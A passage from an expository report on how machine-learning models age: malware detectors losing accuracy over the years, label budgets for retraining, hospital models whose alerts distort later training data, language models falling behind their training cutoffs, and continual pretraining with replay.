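Chow and colleagues found that this minimum affects how much a detector seems to age. They tested the same detector on versions of another Android dataset rebuilt with different minimums. Over the last 18 months of the test, its AUT was 0.84 with a minimum of 15 flags, 0.79 with four and 0.68 with two. A lower minimum lets in more malware that few programs recognise, which is harder to detect and makes the decline steeper. The Windows detector might have aged faster on less obvious malware.

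### Results up to 2025

Two newer datasets follow Android malware for much longer. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, collected just over one million apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015 for lack of data. They trained on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding out the last month of each year for the in-period test. The table shows the results for LightGBM, a decision-tree method.

| | In-period | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
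|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 97.5% | 59.5% | 47.2% |
| Malware missed | 1.7% | 50.5% | 64.1% |
| Harmless apps flagged | 2.7% | 1.9% | 1.3% |

F1 was higher in 2019–2022 than in 2018, then dropped sharply between 2023 and 2024. Part of that drop may come from the mix of apps in the data. Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps, but could not find enough malware for some years, including 2023 to 2025. A smaller share of malware lowers F1 even if the detector is just as good. But it doesn't directly affect the proportion of malware missed, so the rise in that proportion from 1.7 to 64.1 percent is better evidence that the detector got worse at detecting newer malware.

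*McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes each of 858,859 apps from the same years by its code and permissions, by its behaviour in a test environment, and by how its functions call one another. The F1 of a LightGBM model trained only on 2013 apps, using code features, fell from 91.6 percent in 2014 to 40.3 in 2016–2017 and 35.7 in 2018–2025. Combining several descriptions raised the 2018–2025 figure to 47.9.

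LightGBM with code features still had an AUC of 84 percent in 2018–2025, so it ranked malicious apps above harmless ones much better than its F1 suggests. Part of the problem may be that its score threshold for classifying an app as malware no longer suits newer apps. A small number of fresh labels might be enough to adjust the threshold, but Kamol and colleagues did not test this.

They did find a possible sign of ageing that needs no labels. They trained one detector on each of the three descriptions and measured how much the detectors agreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, agreement fell from 0.77 in 2014 to below zero in 2024. A company could watch for such a fall before it has any new labels, although the fall doesn't show which detector is wrong.

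### Choosing which apps to label

Kan and colleagues compared three remedies on their Android data:

- Full monthly retraining adds every app from the past month to the training data, with its correct label.
- Uncertainty sampling labels only the apps about which the detector is least sure, then retrains on them each month.
- Rejection leaves the detector unchanged but lets it refuse to classify doubtful apps. Kan and colleagues used a method called Transcendent, which compares each new app with earlier ones that had the same predicted label and puts it in quarantine if it looks too unusual. A person then has to check it.

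| Remedy | Labels over four years | Labels per day | AUT, Drebin | AUT, DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Least certain 1% | 1,993 | 1.4 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Least certain 5% | 10,052 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Least certain 10% | 20,127 | 14 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Least certain 25% | 50,355 | 34 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Full monthly retraining | 201,490 | 138 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Rejection | 0 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

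Labelling just 1 percent of the apps, about 42 a month, gave almost half of the improvement from labelling them all. Further labels helped much less, and going from 25 to 100 percent took another 151,135 labels but raised both scores by only about 0.03.

At 80 labels a day, a company could cover the 25 percent budget but not full retraining. Its real workload, however, would be much larger than in this test. Kamol and colleagues cite about 1.8 million files a day for VirusTotal, 1 percent of which would be 18,000.

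Rejection needs no labels for training, but the quarantined apps need manual checks. Drebin quarantined 29,391 apps and DeepDrebin 35,127, or 20 to 24 a day. Uncertainty sampling on 10 percent of apps required fewer manual checks and gave much better results, because the labels also improved the detector. A company that already checks its quarantined apps could add them to the training data.

With rejection, Drebin quarantined 10,891 apps when 55 percent of its training data was malware, down from 29,391 at 10 percent, and its AUT rose slightly, from 0.54 to 0.56. Kan and colleagues chose the malware share on the last four months of 2014, without using any later data. Over the first two years, DeepDrebin with rejection and an adjusted share reached an AUT of 0.80, slightly more than with labels for a quarter of the apps. Over the full four years, it scored 0.64, against 0.80 with the labels.

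These results probably overstate what retraining can do, because Kan and colleagues used settled VirusTotal verdicts throughout. A company that retrained in June 2015 on apps from May would have had only provisional verdicts.

The problem may be worst for the apps that uncertainty sampling selects. Kamol and colleagues trained detectors on apps whose labels had not changed and tested them on apps whose labels VirusTotal later revised. In 2016, the detectors were clearly less certain about the revised apps than about other held-out apps. This difference almost disappeared by 2023–2025, though there were fewer revised apps to test. When a detector is uncertain about an app, labeling it may require expert analysis, which takes longer than copying the antivirus verdict.

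### Monthly labels over a decade

Kamol and colleagues tested label budgets over a longer period, using a method that Chen, Ding and Wagner published in 2023. Each month, the method picks a fixed number of apps to label and updates the detector with them. The table shows F1 with code features.

| Labels per month | 2014 | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 89.4% | 77.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 91.7% | 82.6% | 67.2% |
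| 200 | 93.7% | 86.2% | 70.1% |
| 400 | 95.9% | 87.0% | 70.5% |

Kamol and colleagues found that detectors updated with even 50 labels a month had a far higher F1 in later years than detectors that were never updated. But doubling the number of labels from 200 to 400 a month raised F1 in 2018–2025 by only 0.4 points, less than the variation between runs. With the same numbers of labels, a second method, CADE, which looks for apps that lie far from the known groups, never had an F1 above about 21 percent in those years, so the choice of method mattered far more than the number of labels.

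Kamol and colleagues conclude that a shortage of monthly labels can't be the whole explanation. But they tested budgets of at most 400 labels a month and didn't include a detector retrained on every app, so their comparison can't show whether 70 percent is a limit of the method or whether recent malware is harder to detect.

The detector's inputs could be another cause. Kamol and colleagues built the list of code features from 2013 apps only, so that no information from the future could leak into the test. A feature that first appeared in 2020 is therefore not on the list, and the detector cannot use it, however many labelled apps from 2020 are added to the training data. A company that retrains its detector can also update the list of features, which takes computing time but no additional labels.

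### When predictions change the outcomes

Sometimes the label arrives on time and is correct, but the model has influenced it. Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 intensive care patients have very low blood pressure, and 40 percent of those 100 would die under ordinary care. A model trained on past records learns this and alerts doctors whenever a patient's predicted risk exceeds 25 percent. Their extra treatment prevents half of these deaths, so the new records show a death rate of 20 percent for this group.

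If the hospital now retrains the model on the new records, it predicts a 20 percent risk for these patients and no longer sends alerts. The extra treatment stops and the death rate returns to 40 percent, until another retraining brings the alerts back.

In general, if r is the risk under ordinary care, a the share of alerts that doctors act on and e the share of deaths that the treatment prevents, then

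recorded risk = r · (1 − a · e).

In the example, r is 40 percent, a is 1 and e is 0.5. If doctors acted on only 60 percent of the alerts, the recorded risk would be 28 percent and the retrained model would still send the alerts. Retraining therefore does the most harm when doctors act on the alerts and the treatment works.

The 20 percent is a correct forecast for patients who receive the extra treatment. But to decide who should receive it, doctors need to know the risk without it, which the new records no longer show. The original model can also seem to have lost accuracy in the hospital's monitoring, because it predicted that 40 percent would die and only 20 percent did. A trigger based on performance would then start the retraining that stops the alerts.

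Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, simulated such effects with records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how often doctors followed the model and how well the treatment worked. They measured specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whom the model correctly leaves alone, while requiring the model to catch 90 percent of those with it. They studied three scenarios:

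- A hospital uses a model that predicts death, then retrains it once. The retrained model lost 9 to 39 percent of its specificity.
- A hospital uses a model that predicts acute kidney injury, then trains a model to predict death on the resulting records. The second model lost 8 to 15 percent of its specificity.
- A hospital uses both models at once. Each reduced the effective accuracy of the other by 1 to 28 percent.

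Lower specificity means more false alarms. If the original model had a specificity of 80 percent, it would wrongly flag 200 of every 1,000 survivors. The model retrained once would wrongly flag about 270 to 510, if the losses are shares of the original specificity, as ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes them.

The second scenario shows that a hospital can damage a model's training data without ever using that model. If doctors prevent kidney injuries, fewer patients with early signs of kidney trouble die, and a new model learns that these signs are less dangerous than they would be without treatment.

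Vaid and colleagues found no way of updating models that worked in all settings. The wide ranges reflect their assumptions about doctors' behaviour and the treatment, which hospitals rarely know in advance. They simulated only yes-or-no predictions from tables of intensive care data. The study shows that retraining can do serious harm, but a hospital can't use the results to predict its own loss.

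### Keeping some labels free of the model's influence

Vaid and colleagues suggest that hospitals may have to record when they use a model. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* likewise stresses the need to track patients affected by predictions. A hospital that logs each alert and the doctors' response can estimate a. If it also knows e from a clinical trial, it can work backwards from the recorded risk:

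r = recorded risk ÷ (1 − a · e) = 0.20 ÷ (1 − 1 × 0.5) = 0.40.

This requires little beyond record-keeping, but its accuracy depends on the estimate of e. If the hospital assumed that the treatment prevented 30 percent of deaths instead of 50, it would estimate the original risk at 29 percent.

Leaving treated patients out of the training data is not a good alternative because, in the example, it would remove every patient with very low blood pressure, and the model could not learn how dangerous the condition is. Comparing treated with untreated patients is also risky if doctors ignore alerts for patients who look healthier than their records suggest, since those patients would have done better anyway.

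Withholding alerts from a randomly chosen group of patients would measure r directly, but the harm can be unacceptable. To estimate a risk of 40 percent with a standard error of 5 points, the hospital would need about 96 patients. If the treatment would have saved 20 of every 100 such patients, withholding the alerts would cause about 19 deaths. A random group is easier to justify when doctors don't know whether the treatment helps, as may be the case for patients near the alert threshold. A hospital that can't introduce a model in every ward at once can also use the wards still waiting for it as a comparison, as long as their patients are similar.

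A lender has no repayment labels for the applicants it rejects. If the model wrongly rejects a certain kind of applicant, retraining can't correct the mistake, because the new data contain no loans to such people. The lender can approve a few rejected applicants at random to see whether they repay.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a lender would normally reject 2,000 applicants a month but approves 100 of them at random. If 30 percent of these default at a loss of $5,000 each and the others bring in $800 each, the experiment costs $94,000 a month. After a year of lending and another year of waiting for the last outcomes, the lender has 1,200 loans and can estimate the group's default rate with a standard error of 1.3 points. Approving only 25 a month cuts the cost to $23,500 but doubles the standard error to 2.6 points. When retraining, the lender should count each of the 100 loans 20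 times, because it stands for 20 applicants the lender would normally reject. Otherwise the model would treat such applicants as much rarer than they are.

Random checks are less dangerous in malware detection, since an analyst can examine an app without letting anyone install it. They can also catch malware that the detector confidently labels harmless, which uncertainty sampling never selects. Because uncertain apps are harder to classify than average, a company can't judge the detector's overall performance from its score on them.

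At 80 labels a day, a company's analysts need five days to label a random sample of 400 apps. If 10 percent of apps are malware, the sample contains only about 40 malicious apps, and if the detector catches half of them, the standard error of the estimated detection rate is about 8 percentage points. The company would notice a large drop in that rate within a month but would need several months of samples to confirm a small one. Labeling random apps also leaves less time to label the ones the detector is uncertain about, which usually improve the detector more.

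## How language models fall behind their training text

A language model learns to predict the next word of a text, and the text itself supplies the answer. Nobody has to label the training data, and developers don't have to wait for outcomes the way a lender or a hospital does. But training a large model from scratch is expensive, so developers do it rarely, and people keep using each model long after its training cutoff.

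Perplexity is the usual measure of how well a language model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 22 is as uncertain about the next word, on average, as if it had to choose among 22 equally likely words. The natural logarithm of the perplexity is the loss, which training minimises. Lower is better for both.

### The first measurements

*Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) found that a language model's error grows as the text it predicts gets further past its training cutoff. The paper compared two versions of a model with 287 million adjustable weights, trained on equal amounts of text. The stale version's text ended in September 2017, while the up-to-date version's included 2018 and 2019. Both predicted the same 24,000 documents from those two years, which neither had seen.

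| Text | Share of the up-to-date version's training text from 2018–19 | Perplexity, up-to-date | Perplexity, stale | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 6.3% | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6% |
| Larger news collection | 34.8% | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16% |
| Abstracts of scientific papers | 14.5% | 21.38 | 23.07 | 8% |

The gap between the versions widened over the two years on all three collections. But for most test months, the up-to-date version was also trained on text from later months, so the percentages are higher than the improvement retraining would have given.

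The stale version fell behind fastest on names and numbers, and it fell behind faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle. Its perplexity was 110 on 287 words that became common only after the cutoff, such as "Novichok". Perplexity was 695 the first time such a word appeared in a document, but 76 the second time if the first was still in the model's context, because the model could copy the word.

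Enlarging the stale model to 448 million weights lowered its perplexity by 5.5 percent, but it fell behind the up-to-date model at the same rate as the smaller stale model. By late 2019, the smaller up-to-date model had lower perplexity than the larger stale one.

Lazaridou and colleagues also asked models with cutoffs from 2012 to 2019 who held various government offices in 2019. Models with earlier cutoffs answered fewer questions correctly, except that the newest model did slightly worse than the one before it. But when models received a news article with each question, those with cutoffs at the end of 2008 and 2009 both had an F1 of 0.47 on questions from 2009.

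In 2022, Agarwal and Nenkova, in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, separated two questions that earlier studies had often run together:

- Deterioration: does the score of one fixed model fall as the test data get newer?
- Adaptation: on the same test data, does a model trained on newer examples beat one trained on older examples? This is the retraining gain.

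They chose four tasks in which the right answer doesn't depend on the date, and divided each dataset into six periods. They trained a separate model on each period's labelled examples, starting from RoBERTa, a 2019 language model. The table shows F1 scores.

| Task | Years | Oldest examples, tested on the second period | Oldest examples, tested on the last period | Newest examples, tested on the last period |
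|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in tweets | 2014–2019 | 67.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 |
| Restoring capital letters in news | 1987–2004 | 97.5 | 94.4 | 95.6 |
| Spotting negative product reviews | 2001–2018 | 69.9 | 73.9 | 78.9 |
| Sorting news articles by section | 1987–2004 | 84.2 | 78.2 | 86.6 |

The oldest model's score fell on two tasks and rose on the other two, but newer examples raised scores on all four by 1 to 8 points. The oldest model's score on tweets rose mainly because the 2019 tweets were easier. Every version scored about 10 points higher on them than on the 2018 tweets.

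Pretraining protected the models. When Agarwal and Nenkova trained a network without pretraining, its F1 on news sections fell from 59.7 to 48.0, and on tweets from 21.8 to 10.1. However, RoBERTa's pretraining text runs to 2019, so it included language from the test years. Agarwal and Nenkova think this overlap mattered little. Their evidence, which comes from only one of the four tasks, is that models using older word representations also improved on reviews written after those representations' cutoffs.

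### One model for every year of the web

The main perplexity comparison by Lazaridou and colleagues had only two cutoffs, and Agarwal and Nenkova used existing pretrained models, most of which had been trained on text from the test years. In October 2026 Thomas and colleagues avoided both problems by training a separate language model from scratch on each year of web text. They did this for three collections that developers use for training: FineWeb-Edu (2013–2025), DCLM-Baseline (2013–2022) and Nemotron-CC (2013–2024). All three come from Common Crawl, a regularly updated archive of large parts of the web.

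Every model had 411 million weights and trained on 8.2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 20 per weight. Thomas and colleagues then measured each model's loss on 67 million tokens from every year in its collection. If L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t of the model trained on year s, the excess loss is

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t).

Comparing two models on the same period, as in the score matrix, removes the effect of the test year's difficulty. Suppose the 2014 model has a loss of 3.10 on text from 2024 and the 2024 model has a loss of 3.00 (invented figures). The older model's excess loss is 0.10, so its perplexity is about 10.5 percent higher. The 16 percent gap that Lazaridou and colleagues found corresponds to an excess loss of 0.15.

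In all three collections, the excess loss was smallest between neighbouring years and grew smoothly as the years got further apart. For a given pair of years, a model trained on the earlier year and tested on the later one did worse than a model trained on the later year and tested on the earlier one.

Thomas and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the direction of time. A more specific reason may be that newer crawls include old pages. Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Improves During Pretraining?* that a crawl year records when the crawler collected a page, not when its facts arose. The 2024 crawl still contains pages from 2014, so the 2024 model trained on much of the same text as the 2014 model, whose crawl contains nothing about 2024. If this is right, the experiment also understates how badly an old model predicts newly written text, since each year's test text includes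 old pages too.

The experiment has other limits. The models are small, and it measures how well they predict text, not how well they answer questions.

### What changed in the text

Thomas and colleagues also found that documents became longer and easier to compress. The mix of topics and the mix of parts of speech moved further from those of 2013 almost every year.

Changes in meaning were measured with a model that turns each document into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for documents about similar things. The average for each year moved steadily away from the 2013 average. By the end, the text within one collection had moved about as far as DCLM-Baseline was from Nemotron-CC in 2013. The collections' filters don't seem to explain this shift, because the quality scores they used stayed fairly stable in most years.

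Some of the change came from how Common Crawl collected pages, rather than from the web itself. Topics shifted most in 2017, when Common Crawl started adding pages within two links of the million most popular sites. The number of distinct sites doubled in FineWeb-Edu and tripled in the other two collections.

AI-written text is a newer influence. In the two collections that continue past 2022, an AI-text detector's average estimate was flat until ChatGPT's release in November 2022, then rose sharply. Phrases typical of AI writing, such as "rich tapestry", also became more common then. The other trends began years earlier, so AI text can't be their main cause, though it may have accelerated them.

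### The stated cutoff and the effective cutoff

Because new crawls contain so many old pages, a developer's stated cutoff can be misleading. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, define the effective cutoff for a source such as Wikipedia as the date of the version that the model matches best. They found it as follows:

1. Take 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles and collect each article's text for every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
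2. Measure the model's perplexity on every version.
3. Average over the articles, leaving out extreme values. The month with the lowest average is the effective cutoff.

Three models trained on the Pile, an open text collection, matched Wikipedia versions from March 2020, the date of the Pile's Wikipedia copy. The RedPajama model's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model best matched versions from mid-2019. More than 80 percent of the Wikipedia documents in its training data were older versions.

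Cheng and colleagues traced the mismatch to two causes. Common Crawl's newer snapshots contain many old pages, and deduplication programs miss copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. The developers of FalconRW, another model, excluded every page from Wikipedia's own site, but the model still matched versions of Wikipedia from around January 2020 because other sites reuse its text. The Pile's creators had deliberately included their Wikipedia copy three times. When other developers removed those duplicates, the effective cutoff moved earlier.

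This method requires the probabilities that a model assigns to words, which companies often keep private. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) requires only the model's answers. Pęzik and colleagues had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from news reports published between 2021 and 2025, checked them by hand and kept the 1,713 whose answers were specific and hard to predict. They had the same language model grade the tested models' answers from 0 to 2, then used a statistical method to find the dates when the average grade shifted.

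| Model | Cutoff stated by the developer | Cutoff the model gives when asked | Dates of the shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

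Asking a model for its cutoff is unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4's average grade was 1.25 for the period before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the model's main training text ended in early 2023 and that its developer added a smaller amount of later text.

The shift in February 2023 probably doesn't mark the end of a training phase, because at least a dozen models from nine developers have one then, and nine companies are unlikely to have ended a phase in the same month. More likely, the questions get harder at that point, or there is less of the web text that all the developers use. When a model has two shifts, the later one is better evidence of its training cutoff. Even that date can be wrong, because developers train chat models to decline questions about events after a certain date. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95 percent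 of the questions after its second shift, while GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32 percent and guessed at the rest.

### Questions about the daily news

If the training text covers recent events thinly, a model should answer questions about the last year before its cutoff less accurately than questions about earlier years. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) found this pattern in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, using 31,510 questions that language models wrote from news articles published between 2020 and 2024. Each question was phrased as a forecast, such as what a new phone will cost. A model may recall the answer from its training text if the event happened before its cutoff, but it has to predict later events.

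The table shows accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, for which guessing gives 25 percent.

| Model | Stated cutoff | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 76.9% | 77.7% | 74.3% | 69.4% | 61.8% |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 70.6% | 70.6% | 66.8% | 56.4% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | March 2023 | 52.4% | 54.2% | 50.7% | 47.9% | 47.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | 50.3% | 50.4% | 44.4% | 41.5% | 43.1% |

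Across all eight models, accuracy fell from 58.3 to 51.7 percent on multiple-choice questions and from 64.7 to 50.7 percent on true-or-false questions, where guessing scores 50 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 8 points between 2021 and 2023, before its training cutoff. People keep writing about an event for years, so a model's training text contains less about recent events than about older ones.

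Dai and colleagues report the average yearly change in accuracy before and after the training cutoff for five models on both types of question. The decline was steeper after the cutoff in only six of the ten cases. The clearest case was GPT-4 on multiple choice, which lost about 4 percent of its accuracy per year before the cutoff and 19 percent per year after it.

All the models also started to decline faster around September 2021, whatever their cutoff. Dai and colleagues suspect that text from before that date is overrepresented in training data. The later questions may also be harder, but testing this would require a more up-to-date model.

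They then gave the models the five most relevant articles from a news archive, all published before the day of the event. Mixtral, an open model, became more accurate as the archive included more recent articles. Llama 3 8B sometimes did worse with articles from before its own cutoff than with none. Both models' accuracy still declined over the years.

Even when given the article that contained the answer, models reached around 90 percent accuracy at best, and most still became less accurate over time. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models' representation of language itself is out of date, so supplying new facts is not enough and developers need to continue training on newer text.

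The evidence for that conclusion is weak because it doesn't come from comparing models with different cutoffs on the same articles. Lazaridou and colleagues did make that comparison and found no difference between cutoffs one year apart. Dai and colleagues also switched to newer models for writing questions in October 2024, which could have affected their results. The results support missing facts as a cause more clearly than outdated language.

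### A changed world or leaked questions?

A model's score can also drop on test questions published after its training cutoff even if the world hasn't changed. If other test questions were on the web before the cutoff, the model may have been trained on them and their answers. Researchers call this benchmark contamination, and many treat such a drop as a sign of it.

*Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) tested that practice. The researchers collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted between May 2023 and June 2025 and used an AI model to turn theorems from them into 1,643 questions that need at least five steps of reasoning. They gave these questions to eight models from four developers, with cutoffs between October 2023 and January 2025. On average, the models scored 2.2 points higher on questions from papers posted after their cutoff than on questions from earlier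 papers.

The result changed when the questions repeated the papers' own wording. Zhang and colleagues blanked out key terms in the abstracts and asked models to fill them in. Among abstracts from an earlier benchmark, three models scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower on those published after their training cutoffs. The drop was 0.7 to 2.3 points for three other models on 400 papers from the new collection.

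They also had an AI model reword 400 programming problems from LiveCodeBench without changing the solutions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed a clear drop on the original problems but not on the reworded ones. The effect was less complete on multiple-choice questions about events from Wikipedia. Rewording shrank GPT-4o mini's drop after its cutoff from 7.6 points to 5.0, and GPT-3.5's from about 2.7 to 0.6. GPT-4 lost 1.0 point on the original questions but gained 2.8 on the reworded ones.

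To see why wording matters, Zhang and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate how much each training document contributed to an answer. They took 40 papers from the public training data of OLMo 2 7B and added other training documents to make a set of 10,000. The source paper ranked first for influence on 77.5 percent of fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5 percent of reasoning questions. Because the paper was in the training data in both cases, Zhang and colleagues stress that questions can be contaminated even when performance doesn't drop.

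These results show that memorised wording can cause a drop, but not that it causes every drop. The reasoning questions can't go out of date, because theorems stay true, but the Wikipedia questions concern new events. Two-thirds of GPT-4o mini's drop on the Wikipedia questions remained after rewording, as one would expect if the model didn't know about those events. Rewording probably also changes how hard the questions are, because GPT-4's gap reversed, and removing leaked wording should only shrink it to zero.

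Scores can also change with the date of the questions for reasons other than these two. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in 2026, on news questions from 2007 to 2020 and on matching scientific citations from 2012 to 2025. Both versions did better on newer news questions and worse on newer citations.

Some evidence suggests that leaks are a minor problem for standard benchmarks, at least in small models. Su and colleagues compared eight models from other researchers, each trained on text crawled in a single year between 2017 and 2024. On six benchmarks, models trained on text from after a benchmark's release gave its correct answers no higher probability than models trained on earlier text. However, Su and colleagues searched only part of the training text for copies and can't rule out leaks.

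A newer language model may score higher than a stale one on the same questions because it has learned new facts or because it has read the questions during training. Comparing the two scores, the usual way to measure a retraining gain, does not distinguish these causes. Developers can separate them better with newly written or reworded questions about the same facts.

### When the right answer changes

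In medicine and law, an answer that was right when the model's training text was published can become wrong. Vladika and colleagues tested eight language models on medical questions for which new evidence can change the verdict. According to a summary in *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026), accuracy fell sharply on questions that needed an up-to-date verdict, and the models often gave the older one because older literature dominates their training text. A model can therefore repeat the old conclusion even when its training text includes the new evidence.

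In an example from occupational health, Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a factory worker with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needs attention. The model relied on older, higher American thresholds, although 15 had been the European Union's limit since February 2024. It gave no hint that its information might be out of date.

Prior and colleagues studied German statutes, where the date of each change is known exactly. With help from an AI model and checks by legal experts, they wrote 115 questions whose answers depend on amendments after November 2024. In one, a tenant objects to an eviction by email in February 2025. The objection had to be a signed letter until January 2025, when email became enough. The table shows how often two models with earlier cutoffs reached the right outcome, and how often their legal reasoning was also fully correct.

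| Help given to the model | ChatGPT-5.1, outcome | ChatGPT-5.1, reasoning | Claude Sonnet 3.7, outcome | Claude Sonnet 3.7, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| Web search | 47% | 3% | 63% | 17% |
| Statutes in force on the date of the case | 83% | 46–50% | 83–87% | 50–51% |

In the last row, a program read the date of the case from the question, discarded every version of the law not in force on that date, and passed the relevant paragraphs to the model. The ranges cover two ways of picking the paragraphs, which worked about equally well.

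Many of the questions are yes-or-no, so guessing would be right about half the time. The unaided models did worse because the questions are designed so that the old law leads to the wrong answer. ChatGPT-5.1 never declined to answer, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined 22 times.

Outdated training data may not explain the whole failure. A second set of 113 questions covered events from before an amendment, so the older law applied, and that law could have been in the models' training data. Without help, three newer models answered only 35 to 50 percent of these questions correctly. They had either learned German statutes poorly or applied the current version by mistake.

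In one of these questions, the police stopped a driver in March 2017 and an officer ordered a doctor to take the driver's blood. At that time the officer needed a judge's order if a judge was available, and parliament did not remove this requirement for drink-driving cases until August 2017. Newer training text could make a model more likely to get this wrong, because more of that text describes the current rule. Web search had a similar weakness. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.20 to 0.24 higher on cases after October 2014 than on earlier ones. Giving the models the statutes in force on the date of the case raised ChatGPT-5.2's score from 50 to 73 percent and Claude Opus 4.5's from 35 to about 80 percent, though DeepSeek V3.2 reached only 44 to 50 percent.

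## Updating language models with newer text

Looking up the law in force on the date of a case only works for questions that someone has built a lookup for. For everything else, the developer has to get newer text into the model's weights. There are three ways to do this:

- Training anew means starting from random weights, with a text collection that includes the newer text.
- Continued pretraining means training the existing model further on the newer text alone.
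- Continued pretraining with replay also trains the existing model further, but mixes older text into each update.

Retraining a language model from scratch repeats all the computation used to train the old one. Continued pretraining on newer text avoids this but can cause forgetting, a loss of performance on older material. Each training step changes the weights to lower the loss on the current text. The same weights also encode older patterns, and a step can damage those patterns if the current text contains no trace of them.

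*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) describes a small experiment in which a network with two million weights learned four tasks on three-digit numbers in sequence: adding, reversing, sorting, and adding with wrap-around. Training on each new task made the network worse at the earlier ones. The researchers eliminated this forgetting by mixing in examples of the earlier tasks that the network had generated itself, without using any stored examples.

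### Eleven years of monthly updates

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, compared the three options using models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights and 114 monthly crawls of the web, from May 2013 to July 2024. Each model first trained on 110 billion tokens from May 2013, then on the rest of its token budget, split equally across the next 113 months. With a total budget of 440 billion tokens, that is about 2.9 billion a month.

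For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, about one every two years, on equal amounts of text from every month available at the time. Together these models used 1.16 trillion tokens, 2.6 times as many as one continually updated model.

In the versions with replay, a share α of each month's tokens came from the new crawl, and the earlier months split the rest equally. In month t, each earlier month therefore supplied a share of

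(1 − α)/(t − 1).

Li and colleagues mainly tested two settings. With α = 1/t, every month supplies an equal share of the tokens, so by July 2024 only about 26 million of the 2.9 billion tokens are new. With α = 1/2, about 1.5 billion are new and each of the 113 earlier months supplies about 13 million.

They also varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. In the basic version, it starts at the same value every month and falls during the month. In the decaying version, the starting value also falls from month to month, so later updates change the model less.

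### Reading the scores

Li and colleagues computed a score matrix for 12 of the monthly models, spaced roughly a year apart. Each cell is an excess loss, measured here against the last of the from-scratch models, which trained on text from every month up to July 2024.

They averaged the cells in three groups:

- Backward scores cover test months before the model's cutoff, so they rise if the model forgets.
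- Same-month scores cover the month of the cutoff.
- Forward scores cover later months.

The table shows the scores of the 3-billion-weight models on held-out web text. Lower scores are better, and zero means the model does as well as the reference model. A score of 0.05 means its perplexity is about 5 percent higher than the reference model's. All the forward scores are well above zero because the reference model has trained on text from the test months and the model under test has not.

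| Method | Tokens | Backward | Same month | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | 440 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| New text only, decaying learning rate | 440 billion | 0.058 | −0.002 | 0.148 |
| Replay, all months equal | 440 billion | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
| Replay, half new text | 440 billion | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Replay, half new text, decaying learning rate | 440 billion | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
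| From scratch every two years | 1.16 trillion | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

The model trained only on new text predicted the current month best and older months worst. Giving all months equal weight nearly eliminated this forgetting of older months, but the model learned too little from each new crawl. Training on half new text and half replayed older text, with a decaying learning rate, matched the models trained from scratch on older months and beat them on current and future ones, using 38 percent of the computation.

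The comparison favors the updated model, which had trained on 440 billion tokens by July 2024, while the newest from-scratch model had trained on 220 billion. When Li and colleagues limited the updated model to 220 billion tokens, its backward score was 0.025 and its same-month score was 0.055, both worse than the from-scratch series. Continued pretraining saved money because each update built on earlier training, but a from-scratch model trained on the same number of tokens scored better.

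The same-month comparison also depends on the two-year schedule for training models from scratch. Li and colleagues always used the latest from-scratch model available, which was eight months to a year old on about half of the test dates. Training from scratch every year would produce a stronger series for comparison but would take almost twice as much compute.

Other ways of preventing forgetting worked less well than replay. Penalising the model for changing its predictions from one month to the next made no difference to the backward score. Slowing changes to the weights that matter most for older months lowered the score to 0.055, still far above the scores with replay. Larger models forgot slightly less than smaller ones, but size mattered much less than replay. With 220 billion tokens of new text only, the backward score was 0.079 for 1 billion weights and 0.072 for 3 billion. When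 half the text was new and the rest was replayed, the scores were 0.028 and 0.024.

### Where replay helps and where it hurts

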